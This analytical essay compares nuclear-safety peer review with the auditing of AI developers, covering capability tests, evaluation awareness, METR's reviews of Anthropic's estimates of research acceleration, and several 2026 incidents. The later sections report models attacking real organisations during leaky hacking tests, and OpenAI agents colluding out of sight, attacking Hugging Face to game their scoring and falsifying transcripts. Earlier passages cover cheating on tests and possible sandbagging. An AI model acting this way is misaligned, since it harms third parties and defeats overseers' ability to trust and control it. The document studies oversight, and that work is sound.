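Nuclear operators may also have more reason than AI developers to be frank with each other. The American industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear company, as E&E News reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. An accident at one AI developer could also hurt the others, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that for many of them, falling behind a competitor is the more pressing threat to survival.

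### What makes AI easier to review

A reviewer with access to an AI model can run it and observe what it does, whereas TEPCO could not produce a tsunami to test how high it would reach. The company had only indirect evidence, which its specialists could find reasons to doubt.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a completed task as concrete evidence of what a model can do, and so a lower bound on its ability. In the invented hacking tests, once a reviewer with better tools gets the model to solve 60 tasks, that settles whether it can pass the threshold of 20, and a second team can repeat the run the next day.

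A model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence than a success. As Rost stresses, tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because someone with better elicitation might still succeed. But a success is what matters for catching a mistake like TEPCO's. TEPCO assumed too small a hazard, and a reviewer who can demonstrate a larger one doesn't have to win a dispute about theory first.

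This is a large advantage, so the nuclear record is too pessimistic a guide to what model-level reviews could find. It doesn't help a team that only audits processes. It also helps less in assessing what a model tends to do, since a model that behaves well in a hundred tests may have recognised them as tests.

### What researchers would borrow from nuclear oversight

Most academic comparisons of AI with nuclear technology are not about peer review. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups: the early history of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group draws mainly on the safety of power plants and other high-risk industries, and Hatz describes that group as "quite optimistic" that AI regulators can adapt proven methods. The idea of an "IAEA for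 AI" faces much more doubt.

That debate is largely about the IAEA's safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, rather than its OSART teams. Rost argues that safeguards work because inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, whereas AI capabilities leave nothing comparable to measure. Rost also argues that an AI inspector would have to be as capable as the system under inspection. That seems too strong, since a reviewer needn't be able to break into a network to see that a model has done so. The argument is more convincing when a model fails a test, because only a very skilled reviewer would notice that the model could have done better.

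*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the IAEA as a model for AI. It argues that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that the IAEA has, by most assessments, succeeded at building consensus and monitoring compliance. Hatz reports that many scholars disagree on both points, because they see no consensus on AI like the one that followed Hiroshima and they stress the IAEA's trouble with enforcement.

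Some proposals try to avoid the measurement problem by inspecting hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes combining IAEA-style oversight with verification built into the chips, and adding audits when someone contests a developer's compliance. Chips, unlike models, are physical objects. But inspectors can learn little about what a finished model can do from a record of how much computing power its developer used, so they would also miss the 60 solved tasks.

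*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through 24 safeguards tools one at a time instead of arguing about the comparison in general. Of the three she discusses in detail, Krawec rates a shared database of public information as the most feasible, because nobody needs a developer's permission to build it. Voluntary reporting by developers comes next. Compulsory hardware inventories come last because they need an authority that doesn't exist. The IAEA gains much of its confidence by comparing a country's declarations with evidence from inspectors and outside sources. AI reviewers could check developers' claims in the same way without an institution like the IAEA.

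Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and conclude that industry-led safety bodies can serve an important function for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the IAEA's site visits to assess safety culture, meaning an organisation's shared attitudes and habits around safety, and reports calls for similar audits of AI developers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered an industry body based on the nuclear industry's INPO, in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). A proposal in Lawfare instead takes finance as its model, where industry bodies make binding rules that the government can approve or change.

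These writers want to borrow different things, so they disagree less than it first appears. The optimists mostly have in mind risk management, incident reporting and safety culture, which a process audit can examine at an AI company much as it can at a power plant. The sceptics ask how anyone would verify what a model can do. One proposal in Hatz's review divides the work between these two concerns, with private auditors checking governance and security and a public body running the model tests that matter most to safety.

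### Is it too early to verify and audit?

By September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers did not intend, some researchers and industry leaders were calling for slower development. People began to discuss how outsiders could verify commitments to slow down, evaluate safety cases and audit developers against their own policies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers this work valuable but thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She works at METR, which could expect to do some of this work.

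Cotra's argument concerns loss-of-control risk, the danger that people will lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems. A reviewer can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to turn out false, and Cotra finds developers' claims about this risk far too high-level for that. For example, nobody could cleanly refute "our model is unlikely to resist human control". A reviewer could check "we gave the model 500 chances to disable its monitoring, and it took none", but would still have to decide what the result meant. Cotra also says no developer has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions.

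Cotra says researchers have no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra also argues that no one can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve AI might suddenly produce much more dangerous ones.

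She therefore wants outside investigators to produce evidence as scientists do, by forming and testing hypotheses. She also wants them to publish as much of it as they can, so that readers have to trust the investigators' honesty but not their judgement. METR tried this in its report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked that company. It published its methods, but not its prompts or code. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence, and questions whether one organisation should do both.

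Cotra's proposal is almost the opposite of WANO's practice. Wahlström and colleagues defended keeping reports confidential, arguing that this encourages people to talk. Cotra argues that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, and that private exchange between them has proved very difficult. Secrecy would also do more harm in AI than in the nuclear industry, which already has public standards. AI researchers still have to develop theirs, and people outside the companies can't contribute much without the evidence.

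Brundage and colleagues, writing eight months before Cotra's essay, make the best case for auditing now. They use "verification" to mean confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Many of a developer's promises can be checked this way. A reviewer can establish whether a company ran its safety tests before releasing a model without a theory of machine deception. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites press reports of leading firms that rushed such tests or ran them only after release. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports Cotra's worry that companies would end up breaking their safety policies "at least in spirit". An auditor can use dates and records to catch a breach of a policy's letter, but catching a breach of its spirit, such as a test too weak to find anything, takes the kind of expertise that Cotra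 says is still immature.

Brundage and colleagues also expect auditing to build useful habits. Early norms about access and disclosure can shape what later laws can require, and developers who expect a review may invest in safeguards sooner. The paper's most concrete evidence is that government testers in Britain and the United States found problems before release, and the developers then fixed them.

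Research on "high-reliability organizations", which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on, gives another reason to review management before the science matures. These organizations can sometimes stay safe with unreliable components because their people actively manage the known limitations. An auditor can check whether an AI developer does this. But people can only manage limitations they know about, so good management gives little protection against an unnoticed mistaken assumption about a model's capabilities.

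Cotra's argument shows that nobody can now credibly certify that a developer's loss-of-control risk is low. It doesn't show that checks on narrower promises are premature, and she doesn't claim it does. The case for auditing establishes that such checks are possible and probably worthwhile. But its evidence of problems fixed before release comes from people who tested models, so it supports testing more directly than it supports audits of promises. The benefit of early norms is predicted, not yet observed. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that auditing requires meaningful standards, and that the two most rigorous of their four levels of audit aren't yet feasible.

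Standardizing audits early could also do harm. TEPCO left Fukushima Daiichi unchanged while it waited to hear whether the standard tsunami method needed revision. A standard audit procedure adopted before anyone knows how to measure the main hazards could give AI developers a similar reason to put off acting on a worrying result.

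## Would a review notice that a developer's assumptions about capability are wrong?

AI developers test a model and use its scores to form an assumption about its capabilities. They then compare that assumption with a capability threshold in the company's policy to decide which safeguards the model needs. A mistake at an early step carries through to the choice of safeguards.

Anthropic's policy on automated research shows the four steps in practice. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic has therefore set a threshold, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI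 development. The company has to estimate how much faster its research has become to know whether it has reached the threshold, and if the estimate is too low, the safeguards will come too late.

METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about this risk twice in 2026. It worked mainly from documents for the first review, published in May, and spent eleven weeks with internal data for the second, published in November.

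### How test results mislead

Test records often contain signs of weak elicitation, the error in the invented hacking case. A reviewer can check how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how much the developer spent on running it.

Test scores can also overstate what AI can do. METR reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI to argue that forecasts based on such tests greatly overestimate how long a research task AI can complete. Naam's explanation is that test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they favour clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that fill a researcher's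 day.

When a model cheats on a test, its score depends on how the tester counts the cheating. Suppose a model takes 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 40, and fools the scoring program on the other 20. The tester can count those 20 as successes, which gives 60 per cent, count them as failures, which gives 40 per cent, or leave them out, which gives 50 per cent. If the company requires stronger safeguards above 55 per cent, the model needs them only if the tester counts the 20 as successes. None of the three scores is clearly right, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

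When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote down while it worked. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, but a checklist works only if the developer answers it accurately.

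Tests also become saturated, meaning that a model solves nearly all the tasks and its score no longer shows how much more it could do. METR often expresses a model's ability as the time a human programmer would need for the tasks it can complete. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates as 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. To keep up, testers need tasks that take skilled people days, which are slow and expensive to prepare. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) mention the problem in the title of their November 2026 update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A developer whose tests are saturated has to rely on softer evidence, such as asking its staff.

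Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability, making its capability score too low, or behave unusually well, making it look safer than it is. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's behaviour. Reviewers can search the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, as METR did when it looked for underperformance in GPT-5, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down. Evidence from everyday work is less exposed to this problem, because an engineer who asks a model to fix a training program is giving it a real task and can see whether the fix worked.

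Even a perfect test covers only the models it is run on. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the period up to July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR learned about, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Members of the public who read the August report in October were therefore reading about models that Anthropic's own researchers had already replaced.

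The last step, from threshold to safeguard, can fail even when the capability assumption is right. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content. It also raised one of its past risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic knew it needed the safeguard but wrongly believed it was in place.

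### The May 2026 review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section of the report using some non-public material and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey on the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions' framing was problematic. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

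People can save a lot of time on work that isn't worth much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about their use of AI, and asked how much more value they created with it, because this can differ from how much faster they worked. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but without AI the researcher might never have bothered. Somebody who adds up the hours saved will get a large number and learn little about how much the research progressed.

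METR also found that Anthropic's summary had mistakenly counted a question one person left blank as a negative answer. One answer can matter in a small survey, though METR treated this as one problem among several.

The most important gap was in Anthropic's argument, which considered whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before then, and that this could contribute to the same danger. Even a large survey in which everyone agreed that the model could not replace a researcher would not have addressed this possibility.

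Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. But Opus 4.6 had been in use since February with no public report that it had automated a key research field, and METR's tests indicated that the model could not do research on its own in such fields. METR therefore accepted the conclusion for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and different framing, along with other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

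Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but its method would have been unreliable for later models. A survey that can't distinguish a small speed-up from a large one will give the same reassuring result until the speed-up is obvious to everybody. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had begun to accelerate in October 2025, four months before the February report.

### The November 2026 assessment

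Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It rated the risk from automated research "low", though with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is, because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic now discussed partial acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

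The private version of the report was less reassuring, with Anthropic's central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two", which was accurate but would have been equally accurate if the true figure had been 1.2.

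METR did much more than compare the two versions. From 12 August to 29 October it carried out a high-access assessment at Anthropic, with a team of four researchers according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long commentary on the assessment, reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic provided:

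- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and figures on how much the company spent on running the models
- records of the computing power used in training and of how efficiently the company used it
- staff numbers, internal surveys, and counts of code written across the company
- internal documents on research that AI had contributed on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff, and frequent meetings with two specialists in measuring the acceleration

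In a small number of cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how steeply these numbers rose over time before and after October 2025, dating unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees got access. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That rate amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier pace every year.

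METR estimated overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mostly as an assistant, though there were signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. METR saw no major bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress over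 the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applied this evidence to the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. Crossing it should trigger preparation, and a company that believes it is still below the threshold has less reason to prepare.

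### How firm is the doubling?

Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the test scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the scores, and it is, because it's hard to tell a single jump from a steeper slope with a handful of models over one year. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. That may well be true, but readers can't check it without the redacted material.

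The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies rather than with its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he came away convinced. METR also ran the analysis with different statistical methods, different sets of tests and some models left out, and nearly every version still gave a figure of around two.

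METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, or because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because the index has sometimes lagged behind what models achieve in practice. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

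Other people also made estimates that year. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from a public figure that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as good as before, all of Kwa's economic models imply that each researcher's output more than doubled. Some colleagues at METR disagreed. At the high end, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

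| Estimate | Factor | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 | Slope of the index, after allowing for one larger training run |
| Anthropic, document released with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's published estimate in September |
| Anthropic, document released with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Acceleration without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, from the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Slope of the index after and before October 2025 |
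| METR, from the private August report | 1.97 | One of Anthropic's leading indicators |
| Kwa, from public code figures | More than 2 | One researcher's output with and without AI |
| Anthropic staff, in informal polls | About 12 | One person's own productivity with and without AI |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The August claim, as Benzinga summarises it, compares research with AI to the same research without it. The slope of the index compares Anthropic's current rate of progress with its earlier rate, whatever caused the change. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This calculation is much cruder than anything METR did, but it shows that a company can be above or below a threshold of two depending on how it reads its own policy.

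The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two. A policy that sets an exact threshold but relies on an imprecise measurement needs a rule for uncertain cases. Without one, the developer can keep reporting that it hasn't reached the threshold until the evidence is overwhelming. The IAEA's view after Fukushima was that an operator with a credible warning should take interim precautions while experts check it, and the same rule would make sense here.

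### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded the day METR published its findings, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds.

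Anthropic later went further than METR. According to Rodriguez, the company wrote in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had passed the threshold it had set for itself, given the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do about them.

Anthropic's answer changed from "not yet" to "yes" within about three months. The August statement may still have been right when Anthropic made it, because the company had finished new models since then and the filing took future ones into account.

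### What a process audit would have found

A process auditor who visited Anthropic after either report would have found much to approve of. The company had a written policy with thresholds, produced its risk reports, and let outsiders criticise them. The table covers how such an auditor, with access to the company's records but no special knowledge of AI, would have fared with the problems in the two reports.

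| Problem | Would a process audit find it? |
|---|---|
| February: blank survey answer counted as negative | Probably, by checking the summary against the answers |
| February: survey too small and too coarse | Only if the audit criteria covered survey quality |
| February: acceleration before full automation left out | Unlikely |
| August: public wording more reassuring than the private report | Yes, if the auditor read both versions |
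| August: best tests saturated | Yes, because Anthropic disclosed it |
| August: actual rate of acceleration | No |

In the February case, the audit would have caught the least important problem, a survey answer that needed correcting. Correcting it would have left the report's argument as weak as before. To notice the missing route to harm, the auditor would have needed to know how AI research could become dangerous and to ask about something the report didn't mention. The auditor would also have had no independent grounds for accepting the conclusion, whereas METR had its own tests of Opus 4.6.

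Process audits would do better in the August case. Anyone who compared the two versions could see that the company had told the public "not yet" while writing privately that it might already have passed a factor of two. Accountants routinely make comparisons like this, and the work doesn't require understanding how models are trained. An auditor could have asked who approved the public wording and whether the company had a rule for estimates close to a threshold. Either question might have led to a more candid report.

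But the auditor would have had to take the private estimate as given. If Anthropic had privately believed that the factor was 1.2 and had said so in public, its private and public estimates would have matched and the audit would have been clean, whatever the real rate was. Like the August wording, the unnoticed gap in the classifier was a mismatch that an auditor could check, in this case between what the company believed and what it had in place. A system-level auditor might have found it months earlier by using records or a simple trial to check whether the filter was running.

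Process audits can therefore catch a developer that knows something and reports it badly, but they can't do much about one that is sincerely mistaken about its model, as TEPCO was about its design basis.

### What more access added

The two METR reviews can't show how access affects what a reviewer finds, because too much else changed between them. METR had little access in May and found a weak argument, then had a lot of access in November and found a crossed threshold. But the May review concerned whether Opus 4.6 and weaker models could automate research, while the November review concerned newer models and how fast the company was progressing. METR studied documents in May, and training data and interviews in November. Anthropic's position had also shifted by August, so METR was no longer responding to the same claim.

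A competent outsider with the February report and some supporting material could see that its argument was weak, without access to unreleased models or weeks of interviews. Similarly, access to the private version of the August report was enough to discover how it differed from the public one, without an eleven-week review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed a different section of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Had they been assigned the section on automated research, they could have read the same admission that METR did.

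High access made the biggest difference to measuring the acceleration. Zvi, who thought the acceleration was obvious anyway, concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump with Mythos. The unreleased models' scores made that reading harder to defend and raised the estimate from Anthropic's published 1.7 to 1.9. That increase is well within the margin of error, but METR could also use training records to rule out extra computing power as the cause of the acceleration, which nobody could have done without access to them.

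Access to internal data also changed the minds of people who already knew the field well. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and according to Rodriguez he now says he was seriously wrong. This looks like the beginning of a shared blind spot, in which a reviewer without internal data would have found a low figure from the developer believable. Not everyone shared it, since Kwa had used public numbers in July to argue for a large effect. But that argument depended on a strong assumption about code quality, which colleagues could reject, and the internal data gave METR firmer evidence to discuss.

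If METR is right that the acceleration began in October 2025, it was already under way when METR wrote its first review. METR raised the possibility in May but could not measure it. With the later level of access, METR might have detected the change half a year sooner. An estimate from the spring would have been vaguer and easier to dismiss, however, because there would have been fewer models to plot and METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

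Even the November assessment left largely untested whether Anthropic had measured its models' full ability. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's scores and used sample tasks and spending figures to partly check how the company had obtained them. If Anthropic's staff had failed to draw out the full ability of Model 4, METR's estimate would have contained the same error. Only a reviewer who ran the model with different tools, as in the invented hacking case, could have found this out.

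## Would a review find a hazard that no one in the industry has recognised?

METR and Anthropic both knew to measure the pace of AI research, because Anthropic had already named that hazard and set a threshold for it. Reviewers are in a worse position when nobody has told them what to look for. That can happen for three reasons:

- Nobody has imagined the hazard, so no expert, document or past incident points to it.
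- People have imagined it but think it remote. Somebody has described how it could happen, and the people in charge consider it too unlikely to act on.
- Some people know about it, but the review's criteria leave it out. Those people may work elsewhere in the company, at a contractor or in another industry.

A checklist can't include a hazard that nobody has imagined. It can include an unlikely one, but asking whether the developer has considered it achieves little, since TEPCO had considered a 15.7-metre tsunami before the Fukushima accident. It is more useful to ask what would happen if the unlikely event occurred, as TEPCO could have asked about its generators. Checklists work best for hazards that somebody already knows about, because reviewers only need to learn about the hazard from that person and add it to the list.

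A reviewer who works through a developer's own list of threats learns mainly how well the developer has prepared for that list, and may learn little about hazards that aren't on it. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises a similar objection to Anthropic's August report, which lists eight ways a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could do catastrophic harm. Zvi argues that dealing with these eight dangers would be good evidence about unexpected ones only if the company hadn't prepared for those eight in particular.

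Three episodes from 2026 involved hazards that developers had overlooked or underestimated. People had at least partly imagined each of these hazards beforehand, but that isn't evidence that unimagined hazards are rare, because nobody can list the ones that haven't appeared yet.

### The Irregular test breaches

Developers hire specialist companies to build some of their hacking tests. In a typical test, the model reads a fictional scenario and must break into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. The developer turns off the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability, so the test is safe only if its environment is sealed off from real systems.

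Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which it wasn't. The contractor was Irregular, the specialist in measuring skill at cyberattack. Anthropic's instructions told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

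- The fictional target in one test shared its name with a real company's website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

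The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That breach went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR. Anthropic therefore found the oldest breach while preparing for an outside review, before the reviewers had read anything. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

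At least two other developers had trouble with tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular also operated the environments behind a disclosure by Meta and an incident OpenAI reported with its own models on 4 August. Sharing a contractor doesn't show that one fault caused all three cases, or that the other two went unnoticed for as long as Anthropic's.

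Nobody involved in Anthropic's tests reported a problem. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and the first two victims it reached hadn't detected the activity. It began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and had identified the first three by the next day. Casar (2026), a US congressman, wrote to the company that he saw nothing in its answers to suggest its own systems would ever have caught them.

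A checklist would have caught one of the episode's two hazards, the open internet connection, more easily than the other. Such connections are a familiar fault, and a reviewer could have found this one by trying to load a public web page from a test machine. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the test logs live, would have helped.

The models' behaviour was harder to foresee. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it judged the models more harshly, finding that they had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. Staff re-ran Mythos 5 from the middle of its test and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the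 model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic had already published milder examples of this behaviour, so people at the company knew about the tendency. But none of its tests before release had used a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs about whether it was real, the conditions that brought out the worst form of the behaviour. Once Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent.

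No outside review on record had examined these test environments. METR publishes a dated list of its assessments, and none from before July 2026 focuses on contractors' test environments. The closest is a March exercise in which, according to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The January breach had already happened by then, but the exercise was meant to find ways past the monitoring, not to search old tests. Reviews therefore need to cover test environments, including those that contractors run.

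Irregular was one of the outsiders Anthropic relied on for independent assessment. Anthropic brought in this specialist to measure one hazard, and the testing created another that neither company was watching for. A reviewer who counts outside testing as a strength in a developer's safety work should therefore also ask who oversees the testers' work.

An outside body came across similar behaviour by testing the models itself. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, this time deliberately giving them internet access. According to ai.rud.is, a model acted against real targets without permission in ten runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions. ComplexDiscovery adds that the most serious attempts failed and that the institute found no harm from them. Running a model under new conditions can expose a tendency that isn't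 on anyone's checklist, although this test put strangers at risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking tests on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each copy ran as an agent, working through its task on its own with software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the unreleased model was the main driver of the incident that followed.

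OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation from one another and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI.

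Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They divided the work, and some risked their own scores on experiments that gave the others information. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents were trying to get round a check that, as METR understood it, OpenAI hadn't built.

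The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. That should worry any reviewer who treats a transcript as a reliable record of what a model did.

There had been warning signs for two months, as the timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes on a shared internal service |
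| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team sees signs of both activities |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
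| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

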